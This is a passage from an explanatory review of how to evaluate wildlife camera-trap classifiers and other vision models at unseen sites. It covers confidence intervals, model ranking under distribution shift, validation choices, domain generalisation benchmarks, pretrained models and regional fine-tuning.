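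With few sites, the bootstrap understates the uncertainty. A resample of nine cameras contains about six different ones on average. Even when site scores follow a normal distribution, the interval is about 20% too narrow with nine sites and 37% with five. A simple alternative is to calculate one score per site and use the t distribution, which accounts for the small sample. With nine sites, the interval is the average plus or minus 2.31 standard errors instead of 1.96. No method can supply information about kinds of site that are missing from the test. With a single held-out site, as in the Camelyon17 test, the data contain no evidence about the variation between sites.

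### Intervals for macro F1 when some classes are rare

*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) reports that most studies give no interval for F1, and that the intervals others give often have problems, such as containing the true value much more or less often than they should. Rare classes add a further difficulty for macro F1. In Fergus's MammalWeb test, muntjac and red squirrel have three images each, and each set of three comes from a single sequence. When he resampled the sequences, each species was missing from many resamples, and when it was present, its F1 was usually 0 or 1. The resulting intervals for macro F1 are wide and asymmetric.

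A class found in only one group is missing from about 37% of resamples. The evaluator must then either leave the class out, so that the average covers different species in different resamples, or count it as 0. With 20 classes, one class switching between 0 and 1 moves macro F1 by 5 points. The method of Hong and colleagues does not avoid this problem, because it assumes scores are not at 0 or 1.

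The evaluator can give a more informative result by choosing in advance the classes that occur at enough sites, say ten, and reporting macro F1 with an interval for those. For the other classes, the evaluator can report raw counts, such as "0 of 3 muntjac images, from one sequence". Labelling more frames from that sequence would add almost no information, but images of a few muntjac from other cameras would help.

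## Choosing between models when the site is new

A developer who picks the model with the best test score needs it to be the best at the new site too. There are now many models to choose from. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) describes a shift from training classifiers from scratch to adapting pretrained ones. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, count more than 1.9 million pretrained models on Hugging Face alone.

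### Scores that fall on a line

The best evidence that model rankings carry over to new data comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, for which Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They plotted each model's score on new data against its score on familiar data.

Both axes have a probit scale, which places an accuracy p at Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% is at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. Ordinary percentages squeeze the best models together near 100%, which bends the pattern. On the probit scale, the points for many shifts lie close to a straight line,

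Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for. The camera-trap rows use macro F1 instead of accuracy.

| Familiar data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
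| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides | Slides from another hospital | 0.40 |

Where the models' results fell close to the line, training a model for longer, on more images or with different settings moved it along the line but not off it.

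Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of this regularity. Suppose that images are points in d dimensions, and that the two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and it also adds to μ a step in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy),

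with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whichever direction the classifier uses, so the random step hardly matters. The other two changes affect every classifier alike.

The account also predicts that the line should break down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Adding equal noise in every direction does this when the clouds are not round. In a test on CIFAR-10, giving the noise the same covariance as the images raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93. Pretraining can also raise a model above the line if the extra data contain information about the shift.

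### Effective robustness

Researchers call the amount by which a model's new score exceeds the line's prediction its effective robustness. Suppose that ordinary training produces models on a line with a = 1 and b = −0.5, and consider three classifiers for ten species:

| Model | Familiar accuracy | New accuracy predicted by the line | Actual new accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
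| A | 84% | 69% | 76% | 7 |
| B | 90% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| C: model B with half its answers replaced by random guesses | 50% | 31% | 44% | 13 |

Model B is the best choice for a new site because it makes the fewest mistakes there, even though it has no effective robustness. Model A is worth studying for its training method, because its accuracy at new sites is higher than its score at familiar sites would predict. As model C illustrates, mixing in random guesses lifts a model above the line while making it worse everywhere, a loophole that Miller and colleagues point out.

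The pattern was similar on iWildCam. Pretrained networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, tended to lie above the line for those trained without it. But the networks with the highest scores at both familiar and new cameras were trained without weight decay.

### Where the familiar score is a poor guide

On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals were between about 50% (chance) and 95% accurate at the new one. The R² between the two accuracies was still 0.39 after averaging ten training runs of each model, so random variation between runs does not explain the scatter. Varying the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining raised R² to 0.77, or 0.95 with averaging.

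One possible reason is that the new hospital supplied only ten slides. Miller and colleagues tested this by building CIFAR test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of fewer originals. The line fitted well with hundreds of originals per class (R² = 0.94) and poorly with one or two (0.66). A test set with little independent information can therefore make rankings look less stable than they are.

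On iWildCam, the linear relationship between scores at familiar and new sites differed between pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch, so scores at familiar sites cannot be compared directly between the two groups. The table's camera-trap figures also depend on splitting the familiar images by date, for the reason given earlier.

Even for pretrained networks, R² is likely to be lower than 0.881 when a developer is choosing a model, because that figure covers models that range from poor to good, and the developer usually has to choose among a few good ones. If the candidates' scores at familiar cameras are spread only a third as widely, with the same scatter around the line, R² falls to 0.45. If the scores are also normally distributed, the chance that the better of two models at familiar cameras is the worse one at new cameras rises from 11% to 27%. The same narrowing would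 reduce ImageNetV2's R² only from 0.996 to 0.97.

This helps explain how the ranking could change so much when Vyskočil and Picek compared nine architectures on CCT-20. At familiar locations, the best architecture and the second from last were only 3.3 points apart.

### From ImageNet to scientific images

Choosing a pretrained model by its ImageNet accuracy goes further, because it applies a comparison made on one task to a different task. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested whether this works for ecology. The study trained a simple classifier on the fixed features of each of 46 pretrained vision transformers, a common type of network, for nine tasks. These included naming species in camera-trap pictures, telling individual beluga whales apart and recognising animals' behaviour in drone videos.

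ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the average score on these tasks (95% interval 20 to 58%). Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet.

From these correlations, Stevens calculates that the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy does worse on ecology tasks about 22% of the time, or 30% among the better models. But the formula used, ½(1 − ρ), is correct for Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of models directly, and not for Spearman's ρ. If the scores are roughly normal, Spearman correlations of 0.55 and 0.42 correspond to about 31% and 36%, so ImageNet accuracy predicts ecology performance less reliably than the published figures suggest.

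The evidence that the correlation weakens as models improve is less strong. The interval for the better models runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which includes 0.55, and comparing a narrower range of models would lower the correlation anyway. Some of the disagreement may also be noise. On plankton images, the best model of each family scored between 2.1 and 4.2, where guessing gives 2.1.

Stevens lists the best model from each of 11 families. The six with ImageNet accuracies of 80% or more had macro F1 scores of 20.5 to 30.5 on camera traps, and the five below 60% scored 5.4 to 17.2. ImageNet accuracy therefore separates the strong models from the weak ones. But DINOv2 and AIMv2, which tie at 86.7% on ImageNet, are the best and the worst of the six strong models on camera traps.

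Fang and colleagues found much the same after retraining whole networks, which might show more of what a model can do than training only a simple classifier. They tuned 19 architectures on six practical data sets, including images from the familiar locations in CCT-20. Among networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%, the correlation between ImageNet and CCT-20 accuracy was 0.17, and ten more points on ImageNet came with about one more point on CCT-20.

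Fang and colleagues also explain why this does not contradict *Accuracy on the Line*. In that paper, Miller and colleagues mostly kept the classes the same and did no training on the new data, so the two scores measured the same skill under different conditions. A network chosen by its ImageNet score must then learn different classes from different images. For a camera-trap project, accuracy at familiar cameras is therefore a better basis for choosing a model than ImageNet accuracy, although neither can reliably separate models that are nearly tied.

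Pretraining on the relevant subject is not a reliable guide either. BioCLIP 2, a biology model, scored 24.7 on the camera traps, while the general-purpose DINOv2 scored 30.5.

### Rankings under cloud, noise and blur

The most accurate model may not have the most trustworthy confidence scores. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 pretrained encoders for satellite images by accuracy and by expected calibration error. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features for four data sets, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

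They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a complete reversal. The share of pairs that change places is ½(1 − τ). For clouds at the middle severity, τ was 0.39 for accuracy, so about 30% of pairs changed places. For calibration, τ was 0.07, so about 47% of pairs changed places, close to the 50% expected from shuffling the encoders at random. Under sensor noise of the same severity, τ for accuracy was also low, at 0.05.

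These conditions are harsher than most changes of site. The clouds cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%, and the images still show the same places. Each τ is also imprecise because there are only 16 encoders. The encoders were probably hard to rank by calibration even on clean images, where the average error was 0.034 for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.038 for the general ones. Still, agreement with the clean ranking declined with severity for all three kinds of damage, which is unlikely to be chance.

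The calibration ranking under moderate clouds agreed well with the one under the heaviest clouds (τ = 0.72). Testing under the same kind of shift, even at a different severity, was therefore far more informative than testing on clean images. But the kind of shift matters, since Swin-Tiny, the encoder with the best calibration under clouds, was only average under motion blur.

### Which validation set to use

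Developers also choose between models when they pick a learning rate or decide when to stop training, because each learning rate and stopping point produces a different model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method for unseen sources is incomplete without a rule for making these choices.

If models' accuracy at the training sites and at new sites falls close to a straight line, a validation set from the training sites is enough to choose between them, as Miller and colleagues point out. On data like Camelyon17, choosing this way could leave a developer with a model that is barely better than guessing. Validation images from other unseen sites measure accuracy at new sites, but less precisely, because there are usually few such sites. A sensible compromise is to use validation accuracy at the training sites to discard clearly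 weak models, and accuracy at the unseen validation sites to choose among the rest.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) show in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* how imprecise that last choice can be. They trained the standard iWildCam network and kept two versions from each run, one with the best accuracy at the 32 unseen validation cameras and one with the best macro F1 at the same cameras.

| Version chosen by | Accuracy at validation cameras (%) | Macro F1 at validation cameras | Accuracy at test cameras (%) |
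|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6 | 36.6 | 68.6 |
| Macro F1 | 64.1 | 38.3 | 69.0 |

A model that led by 2.5 points at the validation cameras trailed by 0.4 at the test cameras. Irie and colleagues conclude that validation and test scores are only weakly correlated. They compared a handful of saved versions from three training runs, so their evidence concerns small differences between similar models. It is compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that large differences carry over.

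Small differences are hard to measure with 32 cameras. If the difference in accuracy between two versions varies from camera to camera with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the average difference is ±3.6 points, which is more than the 2.5-point lead. Irie and colleagues also found that half of the cameras in the data set have images of fewer than five of the 182 classes, and none has more than 24. The species that count toward the validation score therefore depend on which cameras happen to be in the set.

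Irie and colleagues call for better validation sets without saying how to build them, but their results suggest some precautions. As with test sets, it helps to add cameras rather than images, or to rotate the cameras if there are few. Comparing two models camera by camera, as with the wheat sessions, gives an interval for the difference between them. If that interval includes zero, the developer can treat the models as tied and choose by calibration or running cost.

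The developer should also decide beforehand which score matters, since the version with the best accuracy did not have the best macro F1. Weighting the classes by their expected frequency at the new site makes validation accuracy more relevant.

A comparison is fair only if each model has been tuned the same amount. On the satellite images in WILDS, Irie and colleagues changed the batch size, the learning rate and how often they saved the network. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 31.4% to 34.8%, about the same as the 34.6% reported for Fish, a method designed for distribution shift.

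### Labelling a few images from the new site

If images from the new site are already available, an expert can label some of them to choose between the candidates. Kay and colleagues developed CODA, a method for doing this with few labels. They report that on iWildCam, Camelyon17 and two other WILDS tasks, using the supplied validation set instead selects a model more than one percentage point worse than the best candidate.

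CODA first runs every candidate model on all the images and treats the models' combined vote on each image as its provisional label. It uses these labels to estimate how often each model confuses each class with another, and from that the probability that each model is the most accurate. It then picks the image whose true label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. The expert labels that image, CODA updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats.

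CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best in over half of 26 test tasks, and fewer than 100 in over 80%. The results were weaker where the data came from new cameras or hospitals. Averaged over the first 100 labels on iWildCam, CODA's choice was 2.0 points less accurate than the best model, compared with 2.9 points when the expert labelled random images. On Camelyon17, labelling random images worked better, with an average loss of 1.8 points against CODA's 2.9.

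CODA also did badly on two text tasks where one class was much more common than the other and some models strongly favoured the common class. It chooses models by their accuracy, so it may not suit a survey of rare species. The images it picks are not a random sample, so a model's unweighted average score on them should not serve as an estimate of its accuracy at the site.

Choosing without any labels is riskier still. Kay and colleagues cite several studies in which label-free criteria correlated weakly or even negatively with accuracy on the new data. A likely reason, given in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), is that most such methods rely entirely on the outputs of the model under test, and a shift biases those outputs.

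### Judging a model by the result the user needs

Ecologists usually want labels so they can estimate something else, such as the number of animals in a park. *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (Chan, Brookes and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring models on how well they estimate that final quantity, as well as on accuracy or average precision.

In one of their two case studies, the quantity is the number of chimpanzees in an area. Ecologists estimate it from how often cameras record the animals and at what distance, using a curve, the detection function, for how the chance of detection falls with distance. Chimpanzees that notice a camera may approach it or stay away, which biases the estimate, so experts remove the clips in which this happens. Chan and colleagues trained a classifier to find these clips. It had a mean average precision of 87.8% on the data set used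 to develop it, and they then applied it to 413 videos from new camera locations in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire. These are the resulting population estimates for two common detection functions:

| Detection function | No clips removed | Clips removed by an expert | Clips removed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 2,575 | 1,680 | 2,029 |
| Half-normal | 2,529 | 1,954 | 2,235 |

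The estimates were 21% and 14% higher with the classifier than with the expert. The classifier eliminated about 61% and 51% of the excess that resulted from removing no clips.

The evidence is limited for Chan and colleagues' claim that the classifier scored well but gave a poor result here. The standard errors of the estimates are between 750 and 950 animals, more than twice the differences between the expert's and the classifier's estimates. Both estimates come from the same videos, so the differences may be more certain than these errors suggest, but the study gives no interval for them. Changing only the detection function shifts the expert's estimate by 16%. The average precision was also measured on other videos, so the classifier may have worked less well at the new locations, as the team acknowledges.

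The other case study compares four methods for tracking pigeons' heads, from which researchers infer where the birds are looking. The method with the smallest median position error, 4.1 mm, had a median error of 3.6° in head angle. Another method had a larger position error, 5.3 mm, but a smaller angle error, 3.3°. Both angle errors are within the 5° that the team considers acceptable, so this change of order matters less than a difference in horizontal rotation. The method that its developers had recommended for its position accuracy had a median horizontal rotation error of 5.4°, compared with 2.4° for the method with the best overall angle.

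Ordinary scores and final results sometimes agree. Pantazis and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that estimates of species richness, occupancy and activity patterns depended little on the choice of architecture but did depend on the amount of data and on errors in the labels.

Two models with the same accuracy can give different results because their errors fall in different places. Suppose one model misses 10% of the deer at every camera, while another misses none in open country and 20% in forest. If half the deer live in each habitat, both models find 90% of them. But only the second would make deer seem scarcer in forest than in open country.

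A developer can compute this kind of score by running the ecological analysis on the held-out sites with the experts' labels, then again with each candidate model's labels, and comparing the results. Resampling whole sites gives an uncertainty interval for the difference. The ordinary scores are still needed, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in one survey but not in the next.

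## Narrowing the gap, and checking that it has narrowed

Even the best of several candidate models may do badly at a new site. Developers have tried to prevent this by changing the model's input, the training method, the training images and the pretrained network they start from. Researchers have reported gains from all four changes, but some gains shrink when others repeat the comparison under equal conditions.

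### Finding the animal before naming it

In the 2018 experiment, detectors lost far less accuracy at new sites than classifiers did. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes a system based on that difference. Its detector, now known as MegaDetector, draws boxes around animals of any species without identifying them, and each project then trains its own classifier on the crops. One detector can learn from the images of many projects because the category "animal" is the same in all of them. The classifier only has to learn the local species, and the crops contain little background.

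The team ran the detector on 4.8 million images from six regions of Idaho. Its average precision for telling whether an image contained an animal ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 across the regions. It did well on snowy scenes, although its training data included no camera-trap images with snow. The project's owner estimated that it spared people from looking at about 80% of the images. The detector also mistook branches and rocks for animals, and the team reduced these errors by deleting detections that stayed in the same position for many frames.

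These results cover only the first stage because the Idaho classifier was not yet finished. For the second stage, Fergus cites a large comparison in which classifying crops instead of whole images raised macro F1 by around 25% in relative terms. However, a method can raise scores at both familiar and new sites without narrowing the gap between them.

Tests on crops can also leave out the detector's mistakes. *WildIng* reports CCT-20 results for the images that MegaDetector kept, which were 82% of the cis test images and 74% of the trans test images. The rest were probably a mix of empty frames and animals that the detector missed, and a user of the whole system would count the missed animals as errors. MegaDetector may also have been trained on images from some of these cameras, since its public training sets are in LILA BC, the repository that holds CCT-20.

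### SpeciesNet and its published accuracy

Google's SpeciesNet combines MegaDetector with a single global classifier, trained on more than 65 million images to recognize 2,498 categories. When its confidence in a species is low, it can give a broader label, such as a family. Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that SpeciesNet found 99.4% of the images containing animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct, so it gave the correct species name about 78% of the time.

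The test images came from camera-trap projects that the developers had held out, so the cameras were presumably new to the classifier. This is a much stronger test than a random split. But Birch and Morris give no score for familiar projects, so the size of the gap is unknown. The system could also do badly in some regions despite a good average over projects. The 99.4% is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate. The 94.5% covers only cases where SpeciesNet named a species, and a classifier can raise such a figure by using broad labels more often.

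Fergus tested SpeciesNet on the MammalWeb images from Britain. It gave an animal label to 98.2% of the images with animals and to 7.4% of the empty ones, so the detection stage transferred well. But by my calculation from his figures, it named the correct species in only a little over half of the animal images. It often labelled rabbits "rabbit and hare family" and deer "cervidae family", and rabbits and roe deer make up about half of the animal images. The lower score therefore reflects the local mix of species as well as the new sites.

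### Training methods that use site labels

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training images, regardless of site. Domain generalisation methods use the site labels to look for patterns that hold at every site. R̂_d denotes the average loss at training site d.

CORAL penalises differences between sites in the features that the network computes. If μ_d and C_d are the mean and covariance of the features at site d, it minimises

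average loss + λ Σ ( ‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖² ),

where the sum runs over pairs of sites d and e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, looks for features that make the same final classifier the best one at every site. In practice it multiplies the network's outputs by a number w and penalises the network if moving w away from 1 would reduce the loss at any site. It minimises

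average loss + λ Σ ( ∂R̂_d / ∂w )², with the derivative taken at w = 1.

Group DRO replaces the average with the worst case and minimises the largest R̂_d.

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all have weaknesses on camera-trap data. If one camera photographs mostly deer and another mostly boar, their average features should differ, but CORAL penalises the network for that difference. The IRM penalty is zero for a network that fits every training image perfectly, even by memorising backgrounds, and for one that always outputs zero. Group DRO prioritises the camera with the highest loss, which may just be the one with the darkest pictures or the worst labels.

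Koh and colleagues tried all three on the camera-trap part of WILDS. At new cameras, macro F1 was 31.0 for ERM, 32.8 for CORAL, 23.9 for Group DRO and 15.1 for IRM. CORAL's lead of 1.8 points is small, given that ERM's score had a standard deviation of 1.3 across training runs. CORAL and Group DRO also did not solve the problem at Wakayama, the hardest region in the Japanese data.

### DomainBed and the four locations of TerraIncognita

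Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite that gives every method the same network, data and number of tuning attempts. They found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as the specialised methods, so most of the gains that earlier papers had claimed over ERM disappeared.

TerraIncognita, one of DomainBed's data sets, has 24,788 images in ten classes from four of the Caltech camera locations. Each method is trained on three locations and tested on the fourth. This is repeated with each location as the test, and the final score is the average of the four accuracies. The 2018 paper splits the data differently, so its scores are not comparable with these. The accuracies below are DomainBed's results for ERM, as quoted in *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021).

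| Test location | Images | Most common species | Its share of the images | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 4,879 | Raccoon | 52% | 49.8% |
| L38 | 9,767 | Opossum | 46% | 42.1% |
| L43 | 4,020 | Bobcat | 27% | 56.9% |
| L46 | 6,122 | Raccoon | 24% | 35.7% |

At L100 and L38, always guessing each location's most common species would have been more accurate than ERM. Raccoons and opossums therefore have a large effect on the average of 46.1%, and a method could gain several points just by guessing those two species more often, which macro F1 would reveal.

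Measured accuracy also depends on the rule for choosing the final model. The usual rule holds out 20% of the images from each training location for validation. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 results, ERM averaged 47.2% under this rule and 52.7% when they chose the model using labelled images from the test location. A paper that used the second rule for its own method but quoted ERM's score under the first could report a gain of 5.5 points even if its method were no better than ERM.

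Under the usual rule, IRM averaged 47.9% and Group DRO 47.0%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, averaged 48.9%, also more than ERM. Its lead over ERM came entirely from L100, where it gained 9.8 points. At the other three locations, the changes were +0.6, −1.4 and −2.4 points. Treating the four locations as a sample gives a 95% interval for the average gain of about −7 to +11 points, so four cameras are far too few to detect a gain of one or two points.

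### Published and reproduced scores

Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, retrained a number of methods under one protocol. These are some of their TerraIncognita accuracies beside the published ones:

| Method | Published (%) | Reproduced (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1 | 49.0 | +2.9 |
| CORAL | 47.6 | 41.6 | −6.0 |
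| SagNet | 48.6 | 47.7 | −0.9 |
| RDM | 47.5 | 49.5 | +2.0 |
| IB-ERM | 56.4 | 50.3 | −6.1 |
| IB-IRM | 54.1 | 42.8 | −11.3 |

Ten specialised methods have both a published and a reproduced score. Nine of them beat ERM on the published scores, but only three do on the reproduced ones, and the largest lead is 1.3 points.

The reproduced scores are not conclusive either. Chen and Seghouane used the same general training settings for all the methods, which may suit some penalties badly, but they searched for the best design of their own two methods. Even so, both of their methods scored below ERM on TerraIncognita, at 47.4% and 47.5%. Chen and Seghouane describe their improvements as relatively modest in some settings.

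The same two methods each reached 57.7% with a larger network of a different design. That rise of about ten points is bigger than any reproduced gain from a training method. Chen and Seghouane give no ERM score for the larger network, so the rise may have nothing to do with their methods.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine video, sound, text or sensor readings. They trained 7,402 networks, giving every method the same data splits, the default settings plus ten random alternatives, and the same rule for choosing among those settings. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM.

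Their own results are more mixed than that. For recognising sentiment, the best method was 66.6% accurate and ERM 65.6%. But the gain was more than marginal for diagnosing faults in motors, where the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. A stronger objection to the specialised methods is that their ranking changes with the task. MBCD had the highest average on kitchen videos with sound, at 64.9%, but was slightly worse than ERM on the motors. So a developer can't assume that the method that did best on one kind of data will help on another.

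### More sites or more images per site

Adding training sites is a more direct remedy. A network trained on pictures from three cameras can tell species apart by the rocks and bushes behind them. This is harder with three hundred cameras, because each species appears in front of many backgrounds. Adding more pictures from the same three cameras does not make it harder.

Fergus's results suggest that extra pictures from the same cameras may add little. He retrained his British classifier on random samples of its 42,719 training crops and tested it on the MammalWeb images. It was 88.7% accurate when trained on 10% of the crops and 87.9% accurate when trained on all of them, a difference within the variation between training runs. Random sampling reduces the number of pictures but removes few cameras entirely. If a camera supplied 50 crops, the chance that a 10% sample contains none of them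 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Fergus concludes that further labelling should cover new sites, conditions and easily confused species. This is sensible, but he did not vary the number of sites. A direct test would compare two training sets of equal size, one with many pictures from each of a few cameras and the other with a few pictures from each of many cameras. The comparison of forest grades in Borneo was close to this test, and variety helped. Fergus's classifier had started from a network that recognised European wildlife, so a network trained from scratch might need many more pictures.

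*Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (Lundeberg, 2025) describes a study of how to choose training images. Owen Okuley, Christina Aiello and colleagues trained a model to recognise only desert bighorn sheep, using pictures from a range of local environments. With 10,000 training images, it identified them with almost 90% accuracy. When the training backgrounds were varied enough, the model did about as well at new sites in the region as at the training sites.

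The study supports choosing images for variety, but its result is only partly comparable with those of general classifiers, because recognising one species is easier than telling dozens apart. Accuracy also depends on how common the sheep are, so recall and the false-alarm rate at the new sites would be more informative.

### Large pretrained models

CLIP and similar models have learned from far more varied pictures than any camera-trap project can collect. The question is how much of that variety still helps after training on one project's images. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP, which means continuing its training on a specific task. Their own method, FRR-FT, alters the training images artificially. It penalises the model if its outputs for the altered images move far from those of the original CLIP, or if an image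 and its altered copy get different predictions. These are the macro F1 scores on iWildCam for a medium-sized CLIP model:

| Method | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 8.8 | 11.0 | −2.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 32.8 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| L2-SP, which keeps the parameters near their original values | 38.5 | 26.1 | 12.5 |
| CaRot, another published method | 45.3 | 37.2 | 8.0 |
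| FRR-FT | 51.7 | 39.3 | 12.4 |

FRR-FT scored highest at new cameras in this comparison, 17 points above plain fine-tuning, but that baseline is suspiciously weak. Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50, an older and less extensively pretrained network, scored 31.0 at new cameras with ordinary training, almost 9 points more than plain fine-tuning did here. FRR-FT's gain over the ResNet-50 is about 8 points.

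Even that comparison is uncertain, because the two teams may have used different splits. Yuan and colleagues describe a training set from 323 locations and a test set from 91 others, but WILDS has only 323 locations in total. Their table also contains at least one error. It lists a macro F1 of 59.8 and an average recall of 30.5, but with that recall, macro F1 could not exceed 46.7 even if precision were perfect.

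Without fine-tuning, CLIP was only 15.2% accurate at new cameras in iWildCam. Fine-tuning on images from the wrong region can lower accuracy. *WildIng* reports that a CLIP model with a small add-on, called an adapter, was 84.8% accurate on African camera-trap images after training on them, but only 16.2% accurate on the CCT-20 trans test in the United States. The original CLIP was 34.7% accurate on that test. Some of the drop from 84.8% to 16.2% comes from the different species in the two regions. BioCLIP 2, a newer biology model, also did poorly at many sites in a study of 546 camera traps.

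The WildIng model adds written descriptions to the comparison. One language model describes what each class looks like, a second describes the animal in the picture, and the classifier compares these texts as well as the image. After training on African images, WildIng was 50.1% accurate on the American cis test. The paper's abstract presents this as a 30% improvement over BioCLIP, but BioCLIP was the weakest of the untrained models. WildIng's gain over Long-CLIP, the model it is built on, was 7.7 points on the cis test and 2.4 on the trans test. The gain depended on ChatGPT's descriptions of the classes. With descriptions from three other language models, accuracy on the cis test was 29 to 30%, below Long-CLIP's 42.4%.

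### Whether pretraining had already seen the test images

A camera is new to a fine-tuned model only if its pictures were also absent from pretraining. OpenAI has not published the web images CLIP was trained on, so outsiders cannot check them for pictures from iWildCam or CCT-20, which were online before CLIP's release. CLIP scores low without fine-tuning, so it probably had not memorised many of these pictures with their species names. It could still have been trained on the pictures without useful captions, which might help it after fine-tuning.

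For SpeciesNet the risk is more concrete, because its developers say they trained it partly on labelled images from public repositories. A high score on an old public data set may therefore come partly from cameras whose images were in the training data. Checking one's own training files, as Fergus did, does not rule out this overlap, because the MammalWeb images are public and the networks he started from could already have been trained on them.

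It is safest to test on pictures taken after the pretrained model's release, or on pictures that have never been online. If only older data are available, an evaluator can compare sites whose images were public before the release with similar sites whose images were not. If the pretrained model does much better at the sites with public images, and a model trained from scratch does not, the pretrained model probably benefited from having seen those images during pretraining.

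### Fine-tuning for one region

Fergus examined whether a small team can adapt an existing wildlife model to its own region. He started from DeepFaune, an open classifier for European animals, and replaced its final layer with a new one for 28 British classes. He first trained only this layer, then also adjusted the last few layers of the network. His first version, v1.2, uses an older DeepFaune classifier, and v1.3 uses the one from the latest release, DeepFaune v1.5.0. On a single graphics card, training took 48 minutes for v1.2 and 107 minutes for v1.3.

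He gave each model a strict score, which requires the exact species, and a like-for-like score, which accepts the coarser groups that DeepFaune uses, such as "squirrel" for either of Britain's two species. The table gives percentage accuracy on all 20,212 MammalWeb images and on the 1,850 from contributors whose files did not overlap with his archive.

| Model | Strict, all | Like-for-like, all | Strict, no overlap | Like-for-like, no overlap |
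|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5 | 91.4 | 51.5 | 89.9 |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0 | 73.4 | 61.6 | 79.1 |

v1.2 beats DeepFaune by 32 points on the strict score because DeepFaune has no labels for many British species. On the like-for-like score, v1.2 is 2.6 points behind. Resampling the contributors gives an interval of −0.2 to 4.6 points for that deficit, and on the images without overlap v1.2 is ahead, though not significantly. Fine-tuning therefore gave British users the labels they need without clearly improving recognition at new sites. Fergus draws the same conclusion and recommends reporting both scores.

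Nearly all of the deficit comes from empty frames. Version 1.2 reported an animal in 29.7% of them and DeepFaune in 11.3%, but the two were about equally accurate on images with animals. Because the British classifier has no "empty" class, it must name a species whenever the detector mistakes a bush for an animal. Better classifier training cannot fix this, and version 1.3 made the same number of these errors.

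The problem would be worse in an ordinary survey. Only 14% of the MammalWeb test images are empty, but Beery, Morris and Yang put the usual share at about 70%. If the error rates stayed the same, v1.2 would be about 77% accurate at that share and DeepFaune about 90%. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, since at least five of the 48 supposed false alarms Fergus checked did show an animal.

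Good results at the training sites also hid a possible weakness on a protected species, the red squirrel. On crops from those sites, v1.2 had an F1 score of 0.99 for both red and grey squirrels, but both versions labelled the three MammalWeb images of a red squirrel as grey. Three images are too few to establish an error rate, but a trap for grey squirrels that relied on these labels could harm a red one. Fergus recommends testing with local pictures of the protected species first.

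### Checking a claimed gain

A developer who reads that a method improves accuracy at new sites can check the claim, or repeat the comparison, as follows.

1. **Use the same split.** Both methods need the same training images and the same test images from unseen sites. Empty frames and animals that the detector missed should count in the same way for both, and so should coarse labels. If the method starts from a pretrained model, the baseline should start from the same one.

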